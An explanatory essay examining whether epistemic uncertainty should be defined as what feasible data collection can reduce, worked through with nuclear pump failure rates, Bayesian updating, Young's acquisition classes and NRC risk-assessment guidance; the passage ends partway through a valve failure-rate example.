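# Defining epistemic uncertainty as what feasible data collection can reduce

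## Chance, ignorance and the definition by reducibility

Engineers and scientists who estimate risks commonly divide the uncertainty in their results into two types. Aleatory uncertainty is what the analyst treats as chance, such as which day a pump will fail when its failure rate is known. Epistemic uncertainty is what the analyst treats as lack of knowledge, such as not knowing the failure rate. "Aleatory" comes from the Latin *alea*, which the TU Delft engineering textbook chapter *Uncertainty Classification* translates as the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" comes from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. Machine-learning researchers usually write "aleatoric" for "aleatory".

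Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) recommend the division in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, an often-cited engineering paper, because it makes clear which uncertainties an analyst might be able to reduce. Many authors go further and define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data could reduce, and aleatory uncertainty as the part that no data could. These definitions are ambiguous because "could" may refer to any data that anyone might ever collect, or only to the data that a particular organisation can collect with the money, time and access it has.

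### One pump and its failure rate

Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021) compiled the record of continuously running motor-driven pumps at US commercial nuclear power plants in *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, a report for the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Between 2006 and 2020, 650 pumps ran for a total of 56,750,330 hours and failed while running 129 times, or a little over two failures per million hours.

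Suppose an analyst knew that this pump's true rate was 2.26 failures per million hours. The date of the next failure would still be uncertain. Analysts usually describe this uncertainty with the Poisson model, in which failures arrive at random at a constant rate. In an NRC manual, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) count constant-rate models among the generally accepted ones but warn that they do not suit every case. At this rate, the average wait is about 50 years of running, with one chance in ten that the pump fails within 5.3 years and one chance in ten that it runs for more than 116. A real pump would also wear out, which a constant rate ignores. The spread in failure times is aleatory. Further failure records would not narrow it, because the analyst already knows the rate, which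 is the only number those records could supply.

In practice nobody knows the failure rate of a particular pump. An analyst can express that ignorance as a probability distribution over the rate, with higher probability on more plausible values. The NRC's *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, an undated training lecture, calls this the "probability of frequency" convention. The frequency is how often pumps fail, and the probability is how strongly the analyst believes in each possible frequency.

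For the running pump's failure rate, Ma and colleagues give a gamma distribution, a standard curve for quantities that cannot be negative, with parameters α = 1.970 and β = 872,000 hours. Its mean is α/β, or 2.26 failures per million hours, and 90 per cent of the probability lies between 0.39 and 5.38 per million hours. That range is wide for a record of 129 failures because the curve is fitted at the level of individual plants, whose pumps do not all perform alike. According to the NRC lecture, pooling data increases confidence in estimates for the whole population, but not necessarily for the plant under study.

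To keep chance and ignorance apart, an analyst has to keep the whole distribution, not only its mean. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) use a coin to show why in their widely used survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. If someone knows that the coin is fair, the probability of heads is 1/2. If the coin's bias is completely unknown, so that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, averaging over all the biases also gives 1/2. The mean is the same in both cases, although one person knows everything about the coin that matters and the other knows nothing.

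### Prior, posterior and the effect of new data

The curve from Ma and colleagues can serve as a prior distribution, which describes what an analyst believes before seeing the records of the plant in question. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior plausibility of each possible rate by the probability that this rate would have produced the observed data, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The result is the posterior distribution, which describes what the analyst should believe after seeing the records. A more sharply peaked posterior means less epistemic uncertainty.

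With a gamma prior and Poisson failures, the posterior is also a gamma distribution. If the plant has n failures in t hours, α becomes α + n and β becomes β + t, so the posterior mean is (α + n)/(β + t).

Suppose the plant watches one pump for five years, or 43,800 hours. About nine times in ten it will see no failure, and the mean will fall only slightly, from 2.26 to 2.15 per million hours. If it sees one failure, the mean will rise to 3.24 and the standard deviation will rise from 1.61 to 1.88 per million hours. A single failure can therefore leave an analyst less sure of the rate than before. So data reduce epistemic uncertainty only on average, across the results that the analyst might see.

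### Splitting the variance

An analyst can also measure how much of the uncertainty in a forecast comes from each type. Let N be the number of failures in the next t hours of running, with the plant returning the pump to service after each one, and let λ (lambda) be the unknown rate. The variance of N, which is its average squared distance from its mean, divides exactly into two parts:

Var(N) = E[Var(N | λ)] + Var(E[N | λ])

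Here E means an average, and the vertical bar means "given". The term E[Var(N | λ)] is aleatory. It takes the scatter that would remain if the analyst knew the rate, and averages it over the possible rates. The term Var(E[N | λ]) is epistemic, and measures how far the expected number of failures moves as the rate ranges over its plausible values. In a Poisson model the mean and the variance of N are both λt, so for the pump the formula becomes:

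Var(N) = tα/β + t²α/β²

For one pump over ten years (87,600 hours), the aleatory part is 0.198 and the epistemic part 0.020. Chance accounts for about nine tenths of the variance, so perfect knowledge of the rate would hardly improve the forecast. If ten pumps share a single unknown rate, the two parts over the same period are 1.98 and 1.99. Chance variations partly cancel out across the pumps, while an error in the shared rate affects all of them in the same direction. The analyst's uncertainty about the rate is unchanged, but it now accounts for about half the variance in the forecast.

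The epistemic share in this example is always t/(β + t), which is also the proportion of the variance in the rate that t hours of observation will remove on average. Observing one pump for five years should remove a little under 5 per cent of that variance, and observing ten pumps for ten years should remove about half.

In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) apply the same split to neural networks that carry out tasks such as estimating the distance to each point in a photograph. They place a prior over the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They then run the trained network many times on one image, randomly switching off some of the weights each time. Each run produces a prediction and an estimate of the noise in the data. The variance of the predictions across runs is the epistemic part, and the average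 of the noise estimates is the aleatoric part.

Real analyses usually contain both aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) stress that the two interact in engineering work, and give the example of wind on a building. The wind is aleatory, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from historical records, so their description of the chance rests on incomplete knowledge.

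### How "reducible" entered the definition

With the pump, the uncertainty that comes from ignorance is also the uncertainty that further observation shrinks. These are separate claims, though easily confused. "Lack of knowledge" describes where an uncertainty comes from, while "reducible" means that somebody could do something about it. Authors differ in whether they mention who could do so or what the work would take.

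Drouin and colleagues write that aleatory uncertainty "cannot be reduced by increasing the analyst's knowledge of the systems being modeled", but they define epistemic uncertainty by its source, as a lack of knowledge about the system or model, or of confidence in it. Under these definitions, any uncertainty that shrinks when the analyst learns more must be epistemic, but epistemic uncertainty need not be reducible. For example, uncertainty about a failure rate that nobody could ever measure would still be epistemic, because it would come from a lack of knowledge.

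The NRC training lecture is blunter, labelling aleatory uncertainty "Irreducible" and epistemic uncertainty "Reducible" with no qualification. In its example of a safety relief valve, the number of times the valve will operate before failing is aleatory, and the true value of its failure rate is epistemic. A later example, about a crack spreading through a weld, adds a qualification. How the crack spreads depends on local conditions such as the copper content of the metal and the shape of the flaw. An analyst may treat these conditions as varying at random, or as fixed facts that are "knowable (in principle)". The NRC advises treating them as random when the question is about a randomly sampled location, and as fixed when it is about one specific location. The choice does not depend on whether anyone could actually reach the metal to examine it.

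Hüllermeier and Waegeman also use "in principle". Their example of epistemic uncertainty is the Swahili word *kichwa*. A reader who does not know whether it means "head" or "tail" may be just as unsure as someone waiting for a coin to land, but could easily find out. They write that no further source of information would settle the coin toss "except Laplace's demon", an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of every particle. If "in principle" covers any information at all, including the demon's, even uncertainty about a coin toss is reducible and no uncertainty is aleatory. The NRC lecture describes a similar view, that all uncertainty is epistemic and the aleatory part of a calculation is a device that helps analysts to quantify and communicate uncertainty. Authors who want to keep both types must therefore limit which information counts, even if they do not state the limit.

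Kendall and Gal define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty "which can be explained away given enough data", and aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain however much data anyone collected. They do not specify how much data is enough, or what kind. Elsewhere in the paper, they judge that the large datasets common in computer vision already explain away most epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, describes their definition as the most cited in the deep-learning literature on uncertainty. According to Young, later papers write "epistemic (reducible)" as though the words were synonyms, and researchers check a new method of estimating epistemic uncertainty by showing that its estimates fall as the dataset grows.

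Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call uncertainties epistemic if the modeller "sees a possibility to reduce them by gathering more data or by refining models", and aleatory if the modeller does not foresee one. The label therefore depends on the modeller and the particular analysis. The definition gives no rule for what the modeller should count as a possibility. For example, a modeller might see a way to measure the pump's failure rate but know that no one will pay for it.

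Other engineers tie reducibility to the ability to gather information. Aguirre, Sallak and colleagues (2013), in *On the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty*, call epistemic uncertainty reducible "as long as we are able to gather more information". Li and colleagues write more tentatively that knowledge could improve if "we" were able to gather more. Read strictly, Aguirre and colleagues' wording could mean that the uncertainty stops being reducible once the money or the access runs out. But "able" can also mean that nothing in nature prevents us from gathering more, and they may have meant only that.

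The TU Delft textbook comes closest to mentioning a budget. Its example is a river whose width an engineer has measured at five places along a few kilometres. The width between those places is uncertain, and more measurements would reduce the uncertainty. The textbook therefore says that epistemic uncertainty is "sometimes a matter of time and resources", and that at some point it is better to describe the unknown widths with a probability distribution than to go on measuring. This is advice about when to stop, and the chapter does not claim that the unmeasured widths turn into chance at that point. They will look much like chance in the calculation, though, because the textbook often uses the same distributions for both types of uncertainty.

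"Reducible" can mean reducible in principle or reducible in practice. An uncertainty is reducible in principle if some possible data, at any cost and any date, would shrink it. It is reducible in practice if a named party can obtain data that would shrink it within stated limits on budget, time and access. Young calls the set of data-collection plans that count as available the acquisition class, and argues that reducibility belongs to an uncertainty and an acquisition class taken together. Neither reading is obviously a mistake. The first keeps the label "epistemic" steady but is little help to someone deciding how to spend next year's money. The second is more useful for that decision, but the label can change when the limits do.

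*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 blog post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives a small example of such a move. A chatbot that must answer from the words it has been given cannot reduce its uncertainty. If it may ask the user follow-up questions, it can reduce the same uncertainty, at least until it stops asking. The pump raises the same problem on a longer timescale. An owner who can observe one pump for five years can expect to remove less than a twentieth of the variance in the failure rate, while an owner who can observe ten such pumps for ten years can expect to remove half. Both are ignorant of the same kind of fact, and neither would call that ignorance chance. If "reducible" means reducible with the available resources, does the same unknown change type when the resources change?

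## What "reducible" leaves unsaid: which data, at what cost, by when

If "reducible" means reducible with the available resources, the same unknown does change type when the resources change. The claim that more data would reduce an uncertainty is incomplete until someone specifies:

- the quantity that is uncertain, such as a pump's failure rate or the number of times it will fail in the next ten years
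- the starting knowledge and the risk model, which determine how much there is left to learn
- the permitted data, for example running records only, or laboratory tests as well
- the budget
- the deadline
- the access, meaning which equipment, sites and records the party can reach
- how large a reduction has to be before it counts.

Common definitions leave most of these details open. The table shows how two plant owners might fill them in for the pump example, starting from the same industry-wide curve. The owner of ten pumps assumes they all have the same failure rate.

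| Detail | Owner of one pump | Owner of ten pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Failure rate | Failure rate |
| Starting knowledge and risk model | Industry curve, constant rate | Industry curve, constant rate |
| Permitted data | Running records | Running records |
| Budget | Monitoring for one pump | Monitoring for ten pumps |
| Deadline | Five years | Ten years |
| Access | Own plant | Own plant |
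| Reduction that counts | 10 per cent of the variance, on average | 10 per cent of the variance, on average |
| Expected reduction | 4.8 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Resulting label | Aleatory | Epistemic |

The expected reductions come from the formula t/(β + t), where t is the total running time the owner can observe and β is 872,000 hours. Both owners know equally little about the failure rate today, and they label their uncertainty differently only because one of them can collect more data. The deadline alone could change the label. If the owner of ten pumps had to decide after one year, the pumps would supply 87,600 hours of records, giving an expected reduction of 9.1 per cent, just below the threshold.

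The 10 per cent threshold is arbitrary, but the definition needs some threshold. If any reduction counted, a single hour of running would be enough to reduce the uncertainty about the failure rate, because it removes about a millionth of the variance on average. If only complete removal counted, neither owner could reduce the uncertainty, because t/(β + t) is below 1 for any finite t.

How much uncertainty the data can remove depends just as much on the quantity of interest and on what the analyst already knows. If the owner of one pump wants to predict how many times it will fail in the ten years after monitoring ends, most of the uncertainty is chance, so five years of records would remove only about 0.4 per cent of the variance in that count. If the analyst instead started with the same average failure rate but only a tenth as much evidence for it (β = 87,200 hours), the same records would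 remove about a third of the variance in the rate.

### Money as a reason to stop and as a cause of ignorance

Some authors mention money and time without making them part of the definition. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), further research or intelligence gathering might be desirable when epistemic uncertainty makes a decision difficult, "assuming that time allows and the cost of information gathering is not prohibitive". On this account, the uncertainty is epistemic even if no one can pay to reduce it, and the budget affects only the decision whether to gather more information.

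Li and colleagues point out that engineers can almost never know the full probability distribution of a load or a material strength, for practical or economic reasons, and that this gap brings epistemic uncertainty into the analysis. Under a strict feasibility definition, by contrast, an engineer who can afford to measure less has less epistemic uncertainty, because more of the uncertainty counts as chance.

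The definition does exclude spending on physical changes to a system. *Risk assessment and decision making in civil engineering* (Faber, 2002) describes engineering decisions as a game against nature, where the player can buy either physical changes to a system or knowledge about it. Better knowledge reduces epistemic uncertainty, but aleatory uncertainty changes only if someone changes the system. Replacing an old pump with a more reliable one would make future failures easier to predict, but it would not be a way to learn about the old pump.

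The boundary between gaining knowledge and making a physical change is not always clear. The National Academies write that nobody can change dice, short of loading them, but that people can improve the quality of a sensor and their understanding of how often it errs. Studying the errors adds knowledge, while improving the sensor is a physical change made to get better data.

### What the modeller foresees

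Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen tie the label to what the modeller foresees, so two modellers who agree on every fact about a pump could still label the uncertainty about its failure rate differently, for example because one expects to receive more records.

Other engineers have adopted this approach. *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021), which is about computer models of particular physical assets, classes uncertainty as epistemic if "we foresee the possibility of reducing it" by gathering information, and as aleatory if, from the modeller's perspective, gathering information alone cannot affect it. The label therefore depends on the modelling context. Even a coin flip may contain both types, although it is usually more natural to treat it as aleatory.

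*Hierarchical Bayesian modeling of fluid-induced seismicity* (2017) applies the idea to earthquakes caused by injecting fluid underground. Someone who knew the exact physics and parameter values could in principle predict each earthquake, but nobody does, so the paper treats the timing of earthquakes at a given average rate as aleatory. The rate's parameters vary from site to site, and the paper treats uncertainty about them as epistemic because new data or a better risk model could reduce it. It describes sorting uncertainties into these two kinds as the modeller's duty.

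This rule is workable for a single analysis. Readers learn which parts of the uncertainty the modeller hopes to reduce, and no one has to settle whether earthquakes are truly random. The rule works less well for comparing analyses, because the label depends on which measurement methods the modeller knows about. A modeller who has never heard of a suitable test will call an uncertainty aleatory, and will have to relabel it as epistemic after reading about the test. A modeller may also expect data to reduce an uncertainty and then find that they don't.

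The rule is compatible with a feasibility definition but is not one, because it does not specify whether a test that no one will fund counts as a possibility.

### How time and modelling scale change the type

Factors other than budget can change an uncertainty's type. Michael Faber argued in *On the Treatment of Uncertainties and Probabilities in Engineering Decision Analysis* (2005) that some uncertainties change type as time passes, and that the type can depend on the scale of the modelling.

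The strength of concrete illustrates both effects. Suppose an engineer is designing a beam that a contractor will cast next month. From earlier projects, the engineer knows that the strength of the concrete mix averages 40 megapascals (MPa), with a standard deviation of 5 MPa. Nobody can test the beam before it is cast, so the engineer calls the uncertainty about its strength aleatory.

Once the concrete has hardened, the beam has one particular strength. The engineer has learned nothing about it and would still write down a mean of 40 MPa and a standard deviation of 5 MPa. But someone could now drill a core from the beam and crush it to measure the strength, so the uncertainty has become epistemic. If the owner refuses to let anyone drill, the uncertainty is reducible in principle but not in practice.

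Narasimhan, Faber and colleagues (2011), in *Dealing with uncertainties in modelling, prediction, and decision-making*, illustrate the change with a dike. An engineer choosing its height has to predict extreme water levels. Part of the uncertainty comes from natural variation between years, which they class as aleatory. The rest is epistemic, and comes from the choice of risk model, the limited number of past years available to fit it, and extrapolation to longer periods. Once the water level has occurred and someone can observe it, any remaining uncertainty about it is purely epistemic. If the observation is free of error, no uncertainty remains.

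The TU Delft textbook, by contrast, gives next year's discharge of the Amazon as an example of aleatory uncertainty, on the grounds that models and data cannot reduce uncertainty about the future. In two years, that discharge will be in the past, and people will know it only if someone measured it. Even before then, whether the uncertainty counts as aleatory depends on when the forecast is due. A forecaster on 31 December can use that day's river level to narrow the uncertainty about the discharge on 1 January, but a forecaster six months earlier could not.

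For the same concrete, a more detailed risk model can make more of the uncertainty about strength reducible. A standard deviation of 5 MPa is a variance of 25. Suppose 16 of that comes from differences between batches and 9 from differences within a batch. An engineer who uses one distribution for all concrete of this type will treat the whole 25 as chance. An engineer who gives each batch its own average strength can test samples from the batch that went into the beam. Enough samples would remove nearly all of the 16 and leave a standard deviation of about 3 MPa.

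Narasimhan and colleagues also conclude that if natural variability means whatever further information cannot reduce, its amount depends on the risk model. An earlier chapter of their report describes aleatory uncertainty less carefully, as the "real" variability of the physical environment, which nobody can reduce or eliminate. Both statements can be true only if the engineer has already fixed the risk model.

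More detail may help only up to a point. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) separates uncertainty that is irreducible relative to a chosen model from uncertainty that is irreducible because of the underlying physical theory. A die roll is irreducible only relative to a model, since enough microscopic information would determine the result. The moment a radioactive atom decays is irreducible in the second sense, because according to standard quantum theory there is no further information that would determine it. Few engineering uncertainties are known to be like radioactive decay. For most of them, "irreducible" means "irreducible given this risk model, at this date".

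### Acquisition classes

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen leave the permitted data to the modeller's judgement. Young makes them an explicit part of the mathematics.

Young measures uncertainty by entropy instead of variance. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. For a fair coin toss it is log 2, or about 0.693 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Let Y be the outcome to predict, D the data collected so far, and J a hidden fact that affects Y, such as a pump's failure rate. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts, much as the variance did:

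H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D)

Each term is an average over the data that might have arisen. H(Y | J, D) is the aleatory part, the uncertainty about Y that would remain for someone who knew J. I(J; Y | D), the mutual information between J and Y, is the average amount by which learning J would reduce the uncertainty about Y. It is the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty in machine learning.

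Other measures can give very different answers. The ICLR blog post describes a learner estimating the probability of an event, whose training data have ruled out every value except 0 and 1. One could call its epistemic uncertainty maximal because the two remaining values contradict each other completely, or minimal because only two remain. If the two are equally likely, the mutual information is log 2, its maximum for a yes-or-no outcome.

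An acquisition plan, in Young's terms, is a policy for collecting further observations. It may be adaptive, with each choice depending on the results so far. An acquisition class A is a set of such plans, and always includes the plan of collecting nothing. The epistemic uncertainty that the class cannot remove is:

EU(A) = inf E[ I(J; Y | D, Z₁, …, Zₖ) ]

Here Z₁ to Zₖ are the k new observations that a plan collects, E is an average over their possible results, and "inf" means the lowest value that plans in the class can reach or approach with any number of observations. Adding plans to a class can never increase the uncertainty that remains, because every original plan is still available.

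Young calls k the budget, but the formula places no limit on it. To represent a real budget, an analyst must build the limit into the class of plans, for instance by admitting only plans that stop after 100 observations. The analyst can handle deadlines and access the same way, by leaving out any plan that would finish too late or that needs data from a site the party cannot enter.

In this notation, uncertainty is epistemic under the textbook definition if EU(A) is zero when A consists of unlimited further data from the same source as the training data. Requiring complete removal makes sense when data is unlimited, but it would be far too strict with a finite budget, because even the owner of ten pumps could never reduce the uncertainty about the failure rate to exactly zero. A feasibility definition therefore needs both a restricted class and a threshold, and Young's formula has a place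 only for the class.

### An example with two regions

Young's central example has two regions, 0 and 1, and a hidden bit J that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Observations in region 0 are fair coin flips independent of J, while those in region 1 all equal J. All the training data come from region 0, and the task is to predict an observation in region 1.

A backup pump that has only run in a dry room is a rough physical analogue. Suppose a hidden flaw would have no effect in dry conditions but would destroy the motor in a flood. No amount of dry running would show whether the pump has the flaw, but a single test under water would.

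In Young's example, the uncertainty about region 1 starts at log 2. None of it is aleatory, because someone who knew J could predict the observation with certainty. The mutual information is therefore also log 2. It stays at log 2 after any number of observations in region 0, but falls to zero after one observation in region 1.

Young concludes that there are three types of uncertainty, not two:

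- aleatory uncertainty, which remains even for someone who knows J
- sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which more data from the same source would remove
- mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which only data from a different source would remove.

The mechanism-reducible part is the uncertainty that unlimited data from the usual source would leave, minus what a wider acquisition class would leave. If the wider class includes an observation in region 1, no uncertainty remains. In practice, the wider class may also have limits. If no one can flood the pump or run an equivalent test, some epistemic uncertainty remains under every available plan. Young's three types have no separate name for this remainder, although it is the part that a feasibility definition would relabel as chance.

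The example also shows that a common measure of epistemic uncertainty in machine learning, mutual information, conflicts with a common definition of it as the uncertainty that vanishes with more training data. All the uncertainty in the example is epistemic according to the measure, but none of it is according to the definition, because more training data would never reduce it. If every uncertainty has to be either epistemic or aleatory, the definition implies that all of it is aleatory, which contradicts the measure.

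Young credits several earlier papers with noticing that the source of an uncertainty is separate from its reducibility. The new result is a proof that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition. The proof needs only one counterexample, which does not show how often real problems resemble it. The proof also assumes that "more training data" means more data from the same source.

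### Noisy observations and rare ones

In a second, more realistic version of the example, each observation in region 1 differs from J with probability 0.1. Someone who knew J would still be unsure of the next observation, so 0.325 of the original 0.693 nats are aleatory. The remaining 0.368 nats are epistemic, and no amount of data from region 0 changes them.

Young calls an observation in region 1 a probe, and proves that after k probes the epistemic uncertainty is at most 0.6ᵏ. The 0.6 is 2√(0.1 × 0.9), which measures how much the two possible distributions of results overlap. If the probes were pure noise, it would be 1 and the bound would never fall. After one probe the bound is 0.6, which is still above the initial uncertainty of 0.368. It falls to 0.36 after two probes and about 0.006 after ten. The actual uncertainty, calculated directly from the set-up, falls faster at the start,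 to 0.146 nats after one probe and 0.083 after two.

Real data seldom come entirely from one region, so Young lets each ordinary observation fall in region 1 with a small probability η (eta), and otherwise in region 0. For any η above zero, unlimited data would remove all the epistemic uncertainty, so the textbook definition applies again. But when η is small, this takes many observations. Of n observations, nη are expected to come from region 1, so until n is about 1/η there is a good chance that none do.

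The table shows the epistemic uncertainty that remains, in nats, when one ordinary observation in a thousand comes from region 1. The figures follow from the same calculation as above.

| Observations | None from region 1 | One in 1,000 from region 1 | All from region 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.146 |
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.347 | Below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.207 | Below 0.001 |
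| 5,000 | 0.368 | 0.028 | Below 0.001 |

A party that can collect only 100 ordinary observations has a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing from region 1, and removes only about 6 per cent of the epistemic uncertainty on average. A single observation does far better if the party can choose where to look. Young also proves more generally that, at this error rate, at least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty remains as long as n is below about 0.78/η.

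This result matters more for feasibility than the version in which η is exactly zero, because a real data source may include the informative conditions once in a while. If those conditions turn up once in a million observations and the budget covers a thousand, the uncertainty is reducible in principle but will hardly change in practice. Spending the same money on different data could be much more effective than asking for a larger budget.

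It can also be hard to tell which situation applies. Young offers a statistical test for ruling out the situation in which data from the usual source carry no information about J. In that situation the epistemic uncertainty can never fall as those data accumulate, so a significant fall rules it out. Without a significant fall, the test is inconclusive, because slow learning looks the same over a limited number of observations. The test also requires calculating the epistemic uncertainty correctly, which Young could do because the possible explanations of the data were known in advance.

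### Data that add epistemic uncertainty

The pump example showed that an unlucky result can leave an analyst less sure of a failure rate, even though data reduce that uncertainty on average. If we measure epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, data can increase it even on average.

In Young's simplest example, J and Y are two independent fair bits, and a sensor reports only whether they match. Before anyone reads the sensor, learning J would not help predict Y, so the mutual information between them is zero and all the uncertainty about Y is aleatory. After someone reads it, learning J would reveal Y, so the mutual information is log 2 and all the uncertainty is epistemic.

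A coded message works the same way. The key alone reveals nothing about the message. A person who has only the coded text still cannot read the message, but finding the key would now let them read it.

The total uncertainty about Y is log 2 both before and after the sensor reading, but the reading changes all of it from aleatory to epistemic. So a rise in epistemic uncertainty may mean that a further observation has become worth making, and is not necessarily a loss.

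Young derives an exact formula for the average reduction in epistemic uncertainty from a new observation Z:

reduction = I(J; Z | D) − I(J; Z | Y, D)

I(J; Z | D) is the information Z gives about J, and I(J; Z | Y, D) is the information Z would give about J to someone who already knew Y. In the sensor example, the reading alone gives no information about J, but it would reveal J completely to someone who knew Y. The reduction is therefore 0 − log 2, an increase of log 2.

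A common method in machine learning is to collect whichever observation would reveal the most about the hidden fact. According to the formula, that observation can be useless for the prediction that matters, or even raise the epistemic uncertainty about it.

A numerical experiment showed a milder version of the effect. Young compared two descriptions of a curve that agree between −3 and 3, where all the data lie, but disagree outside that range. The task was to predict the curve at 4. As the number of observations rose from 2 to 32, the epistemic uncertainty increased from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. The new data could not distinguish between the two descriptions, but they sharpened each one's prediction, which made the disagreement clearer. The increase is small and shrinks rapidly for predictions further from the data, but if epistemic uncertainty is the part that data reduce, it should have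 decreased.

### Reducible by some data or other

Defenders of the textbook definition could reply that "more data" never meant more of the same data, and that an uncertainty is epistemic if some kind of data would reduce it. An observation in region 1 would then count, and so would flooding the pump. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's phrase "in principle" suggests this reading, and other authors still use the phrase. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, repeats it and adds that an AI model's training data may be insufficient in quality as well as quantity, for example because they omit rare events.

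Young accepts that this reply removes the contradiction. If the acquisition class includes every conceivable observation, one plan in it is to observe J directly. That plan removes all the mutual information and leaves the aleatory part unchanged. The definition and the measure then cover the same uncertainty, so the two-region example is no longer a counterexample.

However, someone still has to decide what J includes. If it covers only a pump's failure rate, the date of the next failure remains partly a matter of chance, but much less is left to chance if J also covers the position of every crack and grain of dirt in the pump. The reply therefore settles the permitted data, budget, deadline and access by removing every limit on them, but it leaves the quantity and the risk model unspecified.

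Young also objects that researchers do not act on the broader definition even if they believe it. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by requesting more data from the usual source, which would waste money in the two-region example. Researchers usually test new estimation methods by checking whether the uncertainty estimates fall as the dataset grows. This test relies on the same narrower definition, and at least one widely used method has this fall built into its formula.

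A falling estimate of epistemic uncertainty can be misleading. Young trained groups of eight small neural networks on the noisy two-region example and measured how much their predictions disagreed, a common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The disagreement fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true value stayed at 0.368. It fell because training had led all the networks to the same hedged prediction.

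This is good evidence against how some researchers use the definition, but it does not refute the broader definition. It is also weaker evidence against engineers such as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, whose wording covers better risk models as well as more data and does not limit the data to the usual source.

On this reply, "reducible" no longer refers to what a particular person can do. Uncertainty about the failure rate is epistemic for the owner of one pump and for the owner of ten, and would remain so if both lost access to their records. Uncertainty about the concrete beam likewise remains epistemic when its owner forbids drilling. An organisation deciding whether to pay for another year of tests would have to find out separately whether it could learn anything from them.

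## How the research budget moves the line: failure rates in nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear risk analysts estimate how often pumps fail and how often the largest cooling pipes break. Pumps fail somewhere every year, but none of these pipes has ever broken at a commercial plant. Analysts would therefore learn something about pumps from a few more years of records, but almost nothing about large pipes. If epistemic uncertainty means uncertainty that someone can reduce in practice, their uncertainty about pumps is epistemic and their uncertainty about large pipes counts as chance, although the guidance they use treats both as epistemic.

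### Where the guidance puts each uncertainty

In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts list a plant's possible accident sequences and estimate how often each would occur. An event tree starts with a disturbance, such as the loss of outside power, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree traces the failure of one system back to the component failures and human errors that could cause it. Analysts use the rates and probabilities in these trees to calculate the yearly frequency of outcomes such as reactor core damage.

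In the NRC's guidance on uncertainty, Drouin and colleagues treat the trees as the model of aleatory uncertainty. Which disturbance occurs and which components then fail is random, and the trees already cover the combinations, so the guidance doesn't treat aleatory uncertainty any further. But if an analyst leaves a disturbance or a system out of the trees, the resulting uncertainty is epistemic.

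Drouin and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into three types.

| Type | What the analyst does not know | Example | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | The value of a number in the PRA | A pump's failure rate | Put a probability distribution on the value and carry it through the calculation |
| Model | Which of several ways to represent part of the plant is right | How the seals of a reactor coolant pump behave when they lose cooling | Choose one, then check whether a credible alternative would change the decision |
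| Completeness | What the PRA leaves out, and how much it matters | Earthquakes, at a plant with no earthquake analysis | Add the missing part or bound its effect; rely on safety margins and monitoring for omissions nobody has recognised |

None of these definitions depends on whether anyone can afford to remove the uncertainty. Drouin and colleagues expect epistemic uncertainty to be larger where data are scarce, as they are for most events in a PRA because those events are rare. Under a strict feasibility definition, scarce data would make it smaller.

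The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States says analysts in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) generally agree that epistemic uncertainty is "in principle, reducible through further research". It acknowledges that the analysts are often unsure how to classify a particular uncertainty.

### Detail that an analyst could add

The guidance does make one judgement about feasibility. Analysts often simplify a PRA to save work, for example by not counting on a plant's main feedwater system, which supplies water in normal operation and might still work after a disturbance. Drouin and colleagues generally do not treat such assumptions about the level of detail as model uncertainty, because the detail "could be enhanced, if necessary".

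Under the textbook definition, epistemic uncertainty is what more work would remove, so a gap that the analyst already knows how to close is one of the clearest cases of it. But Drouin and colleagues leave such a gap out of model uncertainty because it is so easy to close. They reserve that term for questions on which experts have no agreed answer, such as how the pump seals behave. Experts agree on how the feedwater system works, and the analyst has merely chosen not to describe it.

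"If necessary" assumes that the plant owner can pay for the extra detail once a decision depends on it. Elsewhere, the same guidance allows analysts with limited resources to omit contributors they believe are small, such as fires started by earthquakes. It also mentions issues that nobody has yet developed a method to analyze. Both omissions count as completeness uncertainty, as does any missing detail that a decision turns out to need.

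The owner can then upgrade the PRA, show that the missing part would not affect the decision, or ask the NRC to approve a more limited change to the plant. Money therefore affects which category of epistemic uncertainty an uncertainty falls into, and whether anyone removes it. Under the guidance, it still counts as epistemic rather than as chance, however little money there is.

### A component that fails often enough to study

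Suppose analysts know the failure rate of a type of valve only roughly. Their prior is a gamma distribution with α = 1 and β = 100 years, so its mean is 0.01 failures per year. Plants then record 3 failures in 400 component-years, for example by watching 100 valves for four years. The rule from the pump example updates α to 1 + 3 = 4 and β to 100 + 400 = 500 years. The mean falls to 4/500, or 0.008 failures per year.

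The relative uncertainty (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 1/√α for a gamma distribution, so it falls from 1 to 1/2. The range that contains 90 per cent of the probability narrows from 0.0005–0.030 to 0.0027–0.0155 failures per year.

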